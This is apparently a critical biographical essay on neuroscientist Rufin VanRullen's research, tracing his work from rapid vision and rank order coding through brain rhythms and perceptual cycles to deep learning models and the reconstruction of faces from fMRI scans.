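# Rufin VanRullen: a career from vision science to brain-inspired AI

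## Training and early work on rapid vision, to 2002

Rufin VanRullen is a cognitive neuroscientist in Toulouse who turned to building artificial intelligence in mid-career, after some twenty years of research on how people see. The World Science Festival's profile, *Rufin VanRullen*, lists AI systems based on global workspace theory, an influential theory of consciousness, among his latest work. His career is relevant to people who study AI consciousness because, if the theory is right, he is trying to build the part of a system that matters for consciousness.

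VanRullen is a research director, the senior grade of researcher, at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, which works across all the sciences and hires its researchers for life. He is based at the Centre de Recherche Cerveau et Cognition (CerCo), a brain and cognition laboratory that the CNRS runs jointly with the university in Toulouse. Simon Thorpe, an Oxford-trained neuroscientist, recounts in the profile *Simon Thorpe* that he moved from Paris in 1993 to help create the laboratory. He became VanRullen's doctoral supervisor a few years later.

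### Education

VanRullen studied mathematics and computer science before turning to cognitive science. His CV lists a scientific baccalauréat at Aix-en-Provence in 1992, a general science diploma at the University of La Réunion in 1994, and degrees at Montpellier in mathematics in 1995 and computer science in 1996. He then moved to Toulouse for a year of postgraduate cognitive science, and worked on his doctorate in that subject from 1997 to 2000. During the doctorate he attended a workshop in Colorado on neuromorphic engineering, the design of electronics modelled on nerve cells, and a course in Trieste on computational neuroscience.

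### Ten stages in 150 milliseconds

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses. Since the 1920s physiologists had mostly assumed that the message lies in the rate: a stronger stimulus makes a sensory fibre fire more often, and whatever receives the signal reads off how often. Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen (2001), in *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing*, explained why this looked too slow for vision. (Arnaud Delorme was another of Thorpe's doctoral students.)

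Some neurons high in the primate visual system respond selectively to faces or food only 100 to 150 milliseconds after a picture appears. The signal has to cross about ten layers of neurons to reach them, which leaves each layer little more than 10 milliseconds. Neurons in the cortex rarely fire faster than 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds. So a neuron in any layer has time to fire at most once before the next layer must respond.

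One spike gives a poor estimate of a neuron's firing rate. If a neuron fires at random around some average and produces one spike in 10 milliseconds, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 474 spikes a second. Pooling many neurons narrows the range, but estimating a rate of 100 spikes a second to within 10 requires 281 neurons that all carry the same value. The optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Thorpe and colleagues calculated that with 281 fibres for each point of the image, one type of fibre could sample a grid of roughly 30 by 30 points, far coarser than what people see.

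The same timing limits the signal's route. In feed-forward processing, signals pass from the eye up through successive brain areas, while in feedback they return from higher areas to lower ones. With one spike per neuron at each stage, there is hardly time for feedback, so Thorpe and colleagues concluded that this first, fast recognition is largely feed-forward.

Behavioural experiments supported the premise about speed. In the task the Toulouse group called ultra-rapid visual categorisation, people see a photograph for an instant and report whether it contains an animal. They need only about 150 milliseconds of processing, even for a scene they have never seen. They get about 94% right, and their earliest responses take less than 300 milliseconds. Colour helps little, people are no faster with familiar pictures, and they can still do the task when the picture is away from the centre of gaze.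 In 2001, VanRullen and Thorpe's *Is it a bird? Is it a plane?* replaced animals with means of transport. People were just as fast and accurate, which counts against the idea that evolution equipped the brain with a special detector for animals. A second paper by the pair that year, *The time course of visual processing*, followed the process from early perception to the decision.

### The order of firing as a code

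Thorpe and his colleagues proposed that the order in which neurons fire carries the information, a scheme they called rank order coding. A neuron fires when its accumulated input reaches a threshold, so strongly driven neurons fire before weakly driven ones. The order of first spikes therefore ranks the inputs from strongest to weakest.

Ten neurons that fire once each can do so in 10! (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1) different orders, or 3,628,800. Picking out one of them conveys log2(10!), about 21.8 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. If the receiver only counts how many of the ten fired, there are eleven possible results, from none to all, and the most it can learn is log2(11), about 3.5 bits. Thorpe and colleagues put these beside two other ways of reading the same ten neurons over 10 milliseconds:

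| What the receiver reads | Possible states | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| How many neurons fired | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Which neurons fired | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| The order in which they fired | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |
| The time of each spike, to the millisecond | 10 billion | 33.2 bits |

These figures are upper limits, reached only if all states are equally likely and the receiver never confuses one with another, conditions that are hard for noisy neurons to meet. Exact timing has the highest limit, but Thorpe and colleagues doubted that real neurons could read it without prohibitively complicated machinery.

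The order in which spikes arrive is easier to decode. Suppose a neuron has five inputs, A to E, with connection strengths 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that each arriving spike also triggers inhibition that halves the neuron's sensitivity to later spikes. If the inputs fire in the order A, B, C, D, E, the total drive is 5 + 4/2 + 3/4 + 2/8 + 1/16, or 8.06. In the reverse order it is 3.56. With a threshold just above 8, only one of the 120 possible orders makes the neuron fire. (The paper mistakenly gives the number of orders as 720.) Circuits with roughly this wiring are common in sensory pathways, so the scheme was at least biologically plausible.

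In this work, VanRullen mainly studied how well the scheme would serve the optic nerve. In *Rate Coding Versus Temporal Order Coding* (2001), Van Rullen and Thorpe compared it with two rate codes, one based on the number of spikes and the other on the average gap between them. They used a simple computer model of the retina, with cells that respond to local contrast at several scales. To rebuild the picture from the order of firing, they added up the patch of image that each cell responds to, giving the earliest cells the most weight. They based the weights on the average contrast at each rank across more than 3,000 natural images. In a model retina of 100,000 cells, the weight falls to about half after ten cells have fired, 15% after a hundred and 5% after a thousand. They found that the rate codes were far from optimal for sending information quickly.

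In the simulation, many of the objects in a rebuilt picture are already identifiable when only 1 to 2% of the model's cells have fired their single spike. This result is the source of the "1%" in popular accounts of VanRullen's work. The CNRS went further in a portrait of him for a medal in 2007, writing that 1% of an image's data is enough for the cortex to make out the essential shapes. Nobody had measured what a cortex does with such a signal, and Thorpe and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct data on how many cells in a real retina fire in so short a time.

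They also wrote that experimenters had hardly tested order coding. Later tests have counted against the strong version of the idea. In *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, Rolls and Treves (2011) reviewed recordings from the temporal cortex of monkeys, the region where face-selective neurons are found. (Edmund Rolls had supervised Thorpe's doctorate.) In a sample of 21 neurons and 20 pictures, the full spike count carried more information than the first spike alone, and the order in which different neurons fired added no significant information to the counts. Rolls and Treves also found that a 20-millisecond window contains a good part of the information in the firing rate. This bears directly on the speed argument, because it means that counting spikes across a varied population may be fast enough.

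Some evidence supports the idea that neurons encode information in the order in which they fire. Certain retinal cells, first identified in the salamander, encode the layout of a new image by how soon they fire, as Gütig, Gollisch and colleagues (2013) noted in *Computing Complex Visual Features with Retinal Spike Times*. In *Neuronal Sequences in Population Bursts Encode Information in Human Cortex* (2024), Xie, Wittig and colleagues reported recordings from the temporal lobes of eight people as they sorted pictures into four categories. They could identify the category from the order of firing within short bursts 29.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. Firing rates over the whole task period gave 38.8%. They found that the order was not just a by-product of firing rate. But the effect was small, and the bursts had no clear relation to the moment the picture appeared, whereas the Toulouse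 theory concerns the first wave of spikes after that moment. Order coding looks more credible for some retinal cells than as the general code of the visual cortex.

By 2001, the Toulouse group had itself found a weakness in rank-order coding. The scheme works for a flashed picture, because all the cells start together, but a moving object disturbs the order in which they fire. In *Oscillations and Rank-Order Coding*, Thorpe, VanRullen and colleagues (2001) suggested that an internal rhythm could supply the missing starting signal. As the rhythm gradually makes a whole population of cells more excitable, the cells with the strongest input reach threshold first, regardless of when the light arrived. Brain rhythms soon became VanRullen's main subject.

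### SpikeNet and BrainChip

To test these ideas, the group wrote software that simulates large networks of spiking neurons. *SpikeNET* (Delorme, Gautrais and colleagues, 2001), which VanRullen co-wrote, describes it. The simulator saves computation by keeping a list of the neurons that have just fired and passing on only their signals. The group used it to build feed-forward networks that could find faces in photographs even though each neuron fired at most once.

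A company of the same name followed in 1999. According to the Toulouse Mind & Brain Institute's *SpikeNet Technology S.A.S*, Thorpe founded it with Delorme and VanRullen, who were still his students, and the three had originally invented the image-processing technology it sold under a CNRS licence. Thorpe has said that the two students' doctoral work made him see the commercial potential, as Toulouse Tech Transfer's *De l’intelligence naturelle à l’intelligence artificielle* (2017) reported. The company's customers came to include Bordeaux airport, the French interior ministry and several Las Vegas casinos, where the software recognised cards on the tables.

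BrainChip, a California-based developer of chips modelled on spiking neurons, bought SpikeNet. In June 2016 it announced a binding agreement on terms to acquire the whole company for 10.7 million BrainChip shares and about €530,000 (BrainChip, 2016). As part of the deal, it said it would invite SpikeNet's three founders onto its scientific advisory board, and VanRullen's CV lists the seat from that year. By March 2017 BrainChip was presenting SpikeNet as its French subsidiary (BrainChip, 2017). In 2017 it also licensed a newer learning method, JAST, from CerCo. VanRullen was not among the method's developers, Jake, Amir, Simon and Tim, whose first names give it its name.

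### Caltech and the 2002 natural-scene experiment

VanRullen preferred basic research to the company, and in 2000 he went to the California Institute of Technology on a fellowship to work with Christof Koch. In the CNRS portrait, VanRullen says Koch had made consciousness a fashionable topic again after it had long been left to philosophers. VanRullen began studying attention with Koch, as well as whether perception is continuous or comes in discrete moments.

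The best-known result of VanRullen's Caltech years came from an experiment with Koch, the vision researcher Pietro Perona and Fei-Fei Li, then a graduate student. Psychologists generally held that without attention people can pick out only simple features such as orientation or movement. But the Toulouse work implied that the first pass of recognition is fast and automatic, so it might not need attention. Li, VanRullen and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* by giving people two tasks at once.

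Five letters appeared at the centre of the screen, all T's or L's and each rotated at random, and participants had to decide whether all five were the same. A mask of F's replaced the letters after 133 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the person, so the task required full attention. A colour photograph flashed away from the centre for 27 milliseconds, starting 53 milliseconds after the letters appeared, and was followed by its own mask. Participants released a mouse button as fast as they could if the photograph showed an animal.

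Participants averaged 77% correct on the letter task alone and 76% on the animal task alone. When they did both together, neither score dropped significantly for any participant. The same held when the targets were vehicles. Telling a single T from an L in the same outer position looks easier, as does telling a disk with a red left half and a green right half from its mirror image. Participants scored 74% and 78% on these tasks alone, but 51% on each, no better than guessing, when they also did the central letter task.

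Li and colleagues argued that participants had not briefly attended to the photograph before turning to the letters. Such a switch would have shown up in the scores, because taking just 66 milliseconds away from the letter task cut performance on it from 77% to 66%. Training did not seem to explain the result either. Each participant usually trained for more than ten hours, but the test photographs were all new, and the same amount of practice did not improve performance on the letter and disk tasks.

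The study's main experiment had five participants, two of whom were Li and VanRullen. With so few people, the lack of a significant drop does not rule out a small one. Responses to the photographs also slowed from 491 to 608 milliseconds when participants did both tasks. Li and colleagues attributed this mainly to competition in choosing and making two responses, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

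*Object detection in natural scenes* (2017) later found that people detected animals and vehicles less well when they had a second task, so attending to the right place does help. But performance dropped much less than it did for the coloured disks, where it again fell almost to chance. These results fit the phrase "near absence" in the 2002 title better than any claim that recognising a scene needs no attention at all.

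In *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (2007), VanRullen argued that a whole animal is easier to identify than a two-coloured disk because it belongs to a natural or familiar category. On his account, the visual system already has neurons that respond selectively to such categories, and one feed-forward pass can activate them. It has no such neurons for an arbitrary arrangement of colours. Li and colleagues had contrasted this quick mode with a slower, more flexible one, in which attention might be necessary for a person to become aware of what is there. Recognition could then occur without awareness, a possibility that any theory of consciousness has to account for.

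VanRullen had a permanent post by the time the experiment was published in July 2002, but accounts differ on when it began. In his CV, he dates his time as a CNRS researcher from 2002, but in a short biography, *Rufin VanRullen*, he writes that he returned to CerCo in 2001. According to the CNRS portrait, the organisation recruited him during his first year at Caltech, and he then divided his time between the two continents. Since he was at Caltech from 2000 to 2002, the CNRS most likely hired him in 2001 and he left Caltech the following year. His first CNRS grant as a young investigator, worth €20,000, ran from 2002 to 2004.

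## Brain rhythms and perceptual cycles, 2003 to 2019

In their 2003 article *Is perception discrete or continuous?*, VanRullen and Koch took up a question that philosophers and psychologists had long considered. They asked whether the brain perceives the world as a series of snapshots, even though seeing feels continuous, much as a film looks continuous but is made of still frames. VanRullen recalled in *Perceptual Cycles* (2016) that they had concluded that hard evidence for snapshots was lacking but that nobody could rule them out. He spent much of the sixteen years after the article looking for that evidence.

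VanRullen mainly studied brain rhythms, the regular rise and fall of electrical activity in large groups of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records this activity through electrodes on the scalp, and it shows rhythms of several speeds at once. The alpha rhythm, at about 10 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), is strongest over the visual areas at the back of the head. The theta rhythm is slower, at 4 to 8 Hz. A rhythm's phase is its position in the cycle at a given moment, such as the peak or trough. Neurons fire more readily at some phases than at others, so if vision relies on a rhythm, each cycle should contain better and worse moments for seeing.

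VanRullen distinguished two versions of the idea that perception works in cycles. In rhythmic perception, sensitivity rises and falls with the cycle. Discrete perception makes the stronger claim that the brain sorts events into separate moments. Two flashes that fall in the same moment look simultaneous, but the same two flashes, shifted slightly in time, can fall in different moments and look successive. He thought the difference between the two versions was a matter of degree, but most of his evidence concerns rhythmic perception.

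### The continuous wagon wheel illusion

A wheel on film sometimes seems to turn backwards. Suppose a camera takes 13 frames a second and the spokes pass a fixed point 10 times a second. Between frames, each spoke covers about three-quarters of the gap to the next one. The picture looks the same as if the wheel had moved a quarter of a gap the other way, and viewers see the shorter movement. Some people also see reversals when they watch a real wheel in steady daylight. This "continuous" version of the illusion takes a while to appear, and then it comes and goes.

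If the brain samples motion as a camera does, the speed at which the illusion peaks should reveal the sampling rate. In *Attention-driven discrete sampling of motion perception* (2005), VanRullen, Reddy and Koch found that the illusion was strongest when the pattern repeated about 10 times a second. A model that sampled motion 10 to 20 times a second reproduced their measurements. In 2006 they linked the illusion to changes in the strength of EEG rhythms at around 13 Hz, about the rate the wheel arithmetic predicts.

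The illusion almost disappeared when people were not paying attention to the pattern. In the CNRS portrait, VanRullen suggested that vision runs continuously by default and works in sequence only when attention is involved.

The psychologist Alex Holcombe and his colleagues proposed an explanation that does not require snapshots. The brain detects motion with cells tuned to particular directions, and a repeating pattern also weakly excites cells tuned to the wrong direction. As people keep watching, the cells tuned to the true direction adapt and respond less, so the others can briefly respond more strongly. This would explain why the illusion takes time to appear. In 2004, Holcombe, Keith Kline and David Eagleman had reported that two patterns viewed together reverse at different times, which should not happen if the brain takes snapshots of the whole visual field.

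In 2005, VanRullen co-wrote a reply, *The wheels keep turning*. He reported in 2006 that the continuous wagon wheel illusion is tied to objects, so two wheels could reverse separately if attention samples each on its own. In 2007, he reported that the illusion depends on adaptation but is not identical to it. In *The Continuous Wagon Wheel Illusion and the 'When' Pathway*, VanRullen, Pascual-Leone and Battelli (2008) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the parietal lobe, an area involved in attention and timing that lies well beyond the early motion detectors. The illusion weakened when they disrupted the right side but not the left.

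These results make a purely low-level account hard to defend. They do not establish that vision works in snapshots, though, because attention could also affect which of two competing sets of motion detectors dominates. In 2016 VanRullen still called the illusion a possible "prime demonstration" of discrete perception, but acknowledged that researchers were debating other explanations.

### The blinking spotlight

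From 2005 to 2007 VanRullen was a visiting scholar at Harvard's Vision Sciences Laboratory, and two private foundations, Fyssen and Philippe, gave him small grants. At Harvard he took up an old dispute about how people attend to several places at once. Psychologists often compare attention to a spotlight, and they disagree about whether the beam covers all the places together or jumps quickly from one to the next.

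VanRullen, Carlson and Cavanagh (2007), in *The blinking spotlight of attention*, tested whether attention switches between targets or covers them all at once. They measured how people's detection of a single target improved the longer it stayed on the screen, then calculated what should happen with two or more targets under each hypothesis, since switching would leave each target unattended part of the time. The results fitted switching best, at about seven items a second. To the researchers' surprise, the best fit also had attention sampling periodically when there was only one target, as if the spotlight were blinking. They inferred the blinking from how closely each model's curves fitted the data and did not observe it directly.

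Other laboratories later looked for the rhythm by testing people at many closely spaced delays after a cue. Several found that performance at one place rose and fell three or four times a second. VanRullen argued that a spotlight of attention sampling seven times a second would produce this pattern if people divided it between two places. The Hebrew University's *Focus in Flashes* (2025) gives similar figures in a summary of newer research, with about eight samples a second in total, or four for each of two objects.

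*The whole is faster than its parts* cites evidence for the rival view. In experiments that presented displays too briefly for attention to switch between places, people still showed the benefits of attention at several places at once, especially when the places were on opposite sides of the visual field.

Geoffrey Brookshire criticised the statistics of the delay experiments in 2022. Researchers usually test for a rhythm by shuffling the time points and checking whether the real data look more rhythmic than the shuffled data. But shuffling destroys every kind of pattern in time, so the real data can pass the test without containing any rhythm if performance merely drifts, giving similar scores at neighbouring delays. Brookshire reanalysed published data with tests that allow for drift and found little sign of rhythms.

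In one reply, Re, Tosato, Fries and Landau argued that Brookshire had implemented his non-rhythmic comparison incorrectly, and that a correct version produces few false alarms. In another, Ian Fiebelkorn pointed out that the case for rhythmic attention also rests on recordings from the brain. The 2007 study did not use the shuffling test, so Brookshire's criticism does not apply to it directly, but does apply to much of the later behavioural evidence for the same idea. The European Research Council (ERC) still funds work in this area, including a project from its 2025 call listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. According to its proposal, most studies so far have described attentional rhythms without explaining them.

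### Can brain phase predict what people see?

In September 2007, VanRullen won the CNRS bronze medal, which recognises early-career researchers, and a European Young Investigator (EURYI) award for a project called "Periodic Operations of the Brain". The EURYI award, worth €1,139,000 from 2008 to 2013, allowed him to set up a team in France.

The team's best-known experiment, reported in *The phase of ongoing EEG oscillations predicts visual perception* (Busch, Dubois and VanRullen, 2009), tested directly whether perception is rhythmic. The team flashed a tiny point of light for 6 milliseconds to the right of where each person was looking, with its brightness adjusted so that the person saw it about half the time. The light appeared at an unpredictable moment on 80% of 1,500 trials and not at all on the rest. Since the flash never changed, something in the viewer had to explain why people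 saw it on some trials and not others. The analysis covered twelve people.

To compare phases, the researchers treated the phase on each trial as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face, and averaged the arrows. The average has a length, R, of 1 if every trial has the same phase, and close to 0 if the phases are random. They then combined the values for seen flashes, missed flashes and all trials together:

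Φ = (R_seen − R_all) × (R_missed − R_all)

Because the flashes came at random moments, R_all should be near 0. Φ is positive if seen and missed flashes cluster at different phases, and near 0 if phase makes no difference. Φ peaked at 7.1 Hz, in the theta range, 120 milliseconds before the flash, over the front and centre of the scalp. The effect extended into the alpha range.

Busch and colleagues wrote that phase accounted for "at least 16% of variability in detection performance", which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The 16% is the gap in detection between favourable and unfavourable phases, relative to each person's average. People saw 53.7% of the flashes overall, so they saw roughly 56% at good phases and 48% at bad ones. By the usual statistical measure, a difference of that size explains less than 1% of the variance.

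Mathewson, Gratton and colleagues (2009) independently reported in *To See or Not to See* that alpha phase predicted whether people detected a target, this time using electrodes at the back of the head. VanRullen's group later bypassed the eye by applying magnetic pulses to the visual cortex, which can make people see a spot of light. The chance of seeing the spot differed by about 15% between opposite alpha phases.

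Since then, attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. The failures include a 2014 study that Busch co-wrote and two studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Melcón, Stern and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of near-threshold visual stimuli is influenced by prestimulus alpha-band amplitude*, ran three detection tasks with 28 to 31 people in each. The strength of the alpha rhythm predicted what people saw when the rhythm fluctuated spontaneously, but its phase did not. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence that an effect is absent, found moderate evidence that phase had none. But their tasks had only 360 target trials per person, compared with 1,200 in the Toulouse experiment, so they could have missed a small effect.

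*Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (2026) took the opposite approach, testing six people on 6,020 trials each. Half the trials contained no target, which let the researchers separate sensitivity from willingness to answer "yes". The 2009 experiment could not do this well because each person gave only about nine false alarms. In the new study, sensitivity varied with alpha phase by about 0.21, against an average of 1.54, while willingness to answer "yes" showed no significant change. At the best phase, people had more hits and fewer false alarms, which suggests that the brain's response was less noisy. The group result only just reached statistical significance, and three of the six people showed the effect individually.

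A larger test is under way as part of EEGManyLabs, a project in which many laboratories repeat influential EEG experiments. *An EEGManyLabs study to test the role of the alpha phase* (Ruzzoli, Torralba Cuello and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan to repeat the study by Mathewson and colleagues, with Kyle Mathewson on the team. If the original result holds up, the team intends to run a second experiment in which the target comes at unpredictable times, as it did in Toulouse. The team does not appear to have published results yet. For now, the most reasonable reading is that phase has a small effect on detection under some conditions, which nobody has yet identified.

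Phase should matter most while the brain is processing the flash, but most studies had found the strongest effect 100 milliseconds or more before the flash appeared. *At What Latency Does the Phase of Brain Oscillations Influence Perception?* (Brüers and VanRullen, 2017) used simulations to show that the filters used to measure phase smear the brain's response to the flash backwards in time, which can make the effect seem to peak earlier than it does. The 120 milliseconds in the laboratory's 2009 result may therefore be inaccurate.

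### Perceptual echoes

In 2012 VanRullen and James Macdonald reported a different sign of rhythm that occurs while the brain processes a stimulus. They recorded EEG while people watched a patch whose brightness changed rapidly and at random. They then compared the brightness at each moment with the EEG at a range of later delays. With enough data, this gives the average response to a single brief increase in brightness. The response oscillated at about 10 Hz for several cycles, sometimes for more than a second, whereas an ordinary response would fade quickly. VanRullen called these oscillations perceptual echoes.

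The echoes may have visible effects. The randomly changing patch can appear to flicker regularly at about 10 Hz. In another illusion, people shown two flashes about 100 milliseconds apart see three. VanRullen attributed the third flash to the echoes of the first two adding up and becoming visible. As this explanation predicts, people with slower echoes need a longer gap between the two flashes to see the third.

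Echoes fit rhythmic perception better than a strict version of snapshots, because an echo carries information from one cycle into the next, while the frames of a film are independent. VanRullen accepted this and suggested that the carry-over helps mask the brain's sampling, so the world looks continuous. He and Dubois had made a related proposal in *Visual Trails* (2011) about a side effect of LSD and some antidepressants, in which moving objects seem to leave a series of still copies behind them. They suggested that the drugs might expose past snapshots that the brain normally conceals.

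### The 2016 synthesis and the problem of hearing

By 2016 VanRullen had given up the idea of a single master rhythm. In *Perceptual Cycles* he argued that perception has several rhythms, which depend on the task and brain area. He combined ten EEG experiments from his laboratory, each with 9 to 18 people, and found that EEG phase was related to perception between 5 and 15 Hz, with peaks at 7 and 11 Hz. He tentatively assigned the faster rhythm to sensory processing in visual areas and the slower one to attention. In the wider literature he counted 61 studies of vision and 28 of other senses or combinations of senses, and again found peaks at about 7 and 10 Hz.

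For the stronger claim that perception is discrete, he relied on studies of timing. If each alpha cycle is a frame, people with slower alpha rhythms have longer frames and should more often see two quick flashes as one. Two studies had found this. However, *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) found that a person's alpha frequency did not explain illusions in which motion makes an object appear to be in the wrong place, though this is a less direct test than the two flashes.

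VanRullen acknowledged that most effects were small, that fewer than 10% of the studies used recordings from inside animals' brains, and that nobody knew how many negative results had gone unpublished. He also saw no obvious benefit to perceiving in cycles, which might be a by-product of how the brain is built. Some later writers have been less careful. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* (2026), a review that credits VanRullen with spearheading the field, calls the findings "consistent", which is hard to reconcile with the failed replications.

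Hearing was the main exception to his scheme. Sampling sound ten times a second would destroy the very fine timing needed to hear its pitch and direction. His group found no auditory counterpart to the perceptual echoes, and its first attempt to find an effect of EEG phase on hearing also failed. In *What goes up must come down* (2013), VanRullen and McLelland welcomed the first report of such an effect, which Ng and colleagues had found for theta phase.

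VanRullen came to think that spontaneous rhythms, if they affect hearing at all, act on slower and more abstract features, such as the content of speech or the identity of a voice. Speech also has its own rhythm, and the brain's rhythms adjust to it. In *Perceptual cycles in vision and audition*, a talk abstract published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, he concluded that the sound would influence any cycles in hearing, and that these cycles would also influence how people perceive the sound.

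### P-CYCLES

VanRullen led a team of four independent researchers at CerCo from 2010. From 2015 to 2020, he led a team of the same size called "Perceptual and Attentional Fluctuations". His largest grant of the period was P-CYCLES, an ERC Consolidator grant of €1,860,672 that ran from 2014 to 2019. CORDIS lists the CNRS as the host institution and the only beneficiary.

The proposal had four parts. The table compares them with the final summary in CORDIS's *Perceptual Cycles*:

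| What the team promised | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Explore which perceptual and cognitive operations run in cycles | A "vast range" do, in both vision and hearing |
| Trace the cycles in the brain with EEG, magnetic stimulation and a new brain-scanning method | Cycles start in the sensory cortex and can travel through the whole brain as waves |
| Control the rhythms in order to improve or prevent perception | The team did so |
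| Link slow and fast cycles, from about 2 to 100 Hz, with experiments and computer models | Models connected the cycles to information transmission, attention and predictive coding |

In 2019 Diego Lozano-Soldevilla and VanRullen reported that the 10 Hz echoes travel across the brain as waves, so different areas reach the same phase at different times. If so, a snapshot does not happen everywhere in the brain at once.

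The results for the other parts are harder to judge. The team had called its new method of using functional MRI to watch cycles spread a "key innovation", but the team's final summary gives no result for it. In a 2021 scanning study of the echoes, VanRullen and colleagues described the signatures they had found as "tentative". The summary gives no figures for how much the team could improve or prevent perception. For the fourth part, the summary reports models but none of the promised experiments on how slow and fast rhythms interact. In one of the models, alpha waves arise from predictive coding, the theory that higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones.

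## The move to deep learning and the global workspace, 2017 to 2022

During the P-CYCLES grant, VanRullen began to argue that his field had to take deep learning seriously. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples, and by then such networks outperformed people on some object recognition tests. He gave his reasons in *Perception Science in the Age of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an essay for *Frontiers in Perception Science*, where he had become chief editor the year before.

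Perception scientists, he wrote, had long justified their grant proposals by pointing out that no machine could see as well as a person. They had also used this fact to excuse "baby steps", such as studying how people respond to simple patterns instead of whole objects. Deep learning had removed that excuse, but they were still nowhere near explaining biological vision. "While we were arguing over the details, somebody figured out the big picture," he wrote. He compared ignoring deep learning to lighting a fire by hitting stones together when a flamethrower was lying nearby.

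The essay also listed ways the networks differed from brains. They needed huge numbers of labelled examples. They learned by backpropagation, which traces errors back through the layers to adjust the connections, and which had no agreed equivalent in the brain. Most had no spikes and no real timing, so they could not help explain brain rhythms, and the most successful were feed-forward. VanRullen had worked on spikes, rhythms and feedback. He thought none of these differences was a real barrier, and cited work that was already reducing them.

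One of his arguments went too far. He wrote that deep learning can find any reasonable mapping from inputs to outputs. Since the brain contains such a mapping for every problem in perception, he expected researchers to solve the remaining problems once they had the motivation and the data. But the mathematical results show that a large enough network can represent such a mapping, not that training will find it. He was more careful about the objection that copying a behaviour does not explain it. He accepted that researchers would still have to explain the behaviour, but pointed out that they can inspect every neuron in an artificial network, which they cannot do in a brain.

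In spring 2018 VanRullen was a visiting scientist at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowship* notice advertised a semester-long programme on the brain and computation for that spring. In 2019 he published two studies connecting his work on the brain with neural networks.

### Alpha waves from predictive coding

Researchers still disagreed about what causes alpha waves such as the travelling perceptual echoes. Alamia and VanRullen (2019), in *Alpha oscillations and traveling waves*, offered an explanation based on predictive coding. (Andrea Alamia was a researcher at CerCo.)

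Their basic model has two levels. The lower level subtracts the higher level's prediction from the incoming signal and sends up whatever is left, which is the error. The higher level uses the error to update its prediction. Signals take a short time, ΔT, to travel in each direction, so the higher level gets feedback on its prediction only after 2ΔT. Leaving aside the input and a slow decay, the prediction y changes according to

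dy/dt = −y(t − 2ΔT) / τ

where τ sets how quickly the neurons take in new signals. Because each correction arrives late, the prediction overshoots and then has to come back. A steady oscillation satisfies the equation when the delay of 2ΔT is a quarter of a cycle, so a whole cycle lasts 8ΔT. With a delay of 12 milliseconds, that is 96 milliseconds, or about 10 cycles a second. Delays between brain areas plausibly range from 10 to 15 milliseconds, which gives rhythms of about 8 to 13 Hz, the alpha range. The oscillation is strongest when τ is about 1.27 times ΔT, and this too falls within the plausible range for real neurons.

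Alamia and VanRullen then stacked seven levels of the model. When they fed a random signal in at the bottom, alpha waves travelled up the hierarchy. When they removed that input and fed a signal in at the top, representing expectations from elsewhere in the brain, the waves travelled down. They checked both predictions against existing EEG recordings. In 20 people watching a flickering patch, 36.5% of one-second stretches showed waves moving from the back of the head to the front, beyond what chance would produce, and 13.4% showed the reverse. In 48 people resting with their eyes closed, 8.8% showed forward waves and 41.1% backward ones. Waves between left and right were much rarer and had no preferred direction.

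The two recordings came from different people in different sessions, which weakened the comparison. In *Turning the Stimulus On and Off Changes the Direction of α Traveling Waves*, Pang, Alamia and VanRullen (2020) instead showed the same 13 people five seconds of flicker alternating with five seconds of black screen, and the direction of the waves still changed. *A hierarchical multiscale model of forward and backward alpha-band traveling waves* (2025) reports that later EEG work has generally found the same pattern.

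The evidence for the direction of the waves is therefore stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Alamia and VanRullen conjectured that a brain with realistic delays could not do predictive coding without also producing alpha echoes. Even if that is right, alpha echoes don't show that a brain is doing predictive coding, because the equation requires only delayed inhibitory feedback, which circuits that predict nothing can also have. Alamia and VanRullen acknowledged that the match between the model and the recordings could be a coincidence.

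### Reconstructing faces from brain scans

In the 2017 essay, VanRullen put a photograph of himself through a network trained on 202,599 pictures of celebrities. The network turned each face into a code of 1,024 numbers and then back into a face. These codes form a latent space, where simple arithmetic can change a face's features. Subtracting the average code for clean-shaven faces from the average code for bearded ones gives a "beard" direction. Adding this to VanRullen's code produced a realistic picture of him with a beard.

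VanRullen and Reddy (2019), in *Reconstructing faces from fMRI patterns using deep generative neural networks*, used this latent space to read faces from brain activity. Four men each spent about 12 hours in a functional MRI scanner and saw roughly 8,000 faces. The researchers assumed that the activity at each point in the brain was a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers for the face on the screen:

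Y = XW

Here X holds the face codes, Y the brain activity, and W the weights, which they estimated by ordinary linear regression. They then inverted the equation to estimate a new face's 1,024 numbers from the brain activity it produced, and the network generated an image of the face from those numbers.

They tested the method on 20 new faces per participant, each shown about 50 times to reduce noise. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that describes a face as a blend of 1,024 standard images.

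| Test | Neural network | PCA | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right face from two | 95.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Choose the right face from 20 | 65% | 41.25% | 5% |

When other people compared the reconstructions with the original pictures, they preferred the network's version 76% of the time. The method also classified the face's gender correctly 70% of the time, compared with less than 60% for earlier attempts.

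The comparison may favor the network, because VanRullen and Reddy had passed all the faces through it before showing them in the scanner, so the pictures contained only features that it could represent. They also reported 84% accuracy in identifying which of two faces a person was imagining. This worked only with activity from the temporal lobe, and accuracy was at chance when they used all the selected brain areas together. Each man imagined only one face, so the result rests on four faces and needs repeating.

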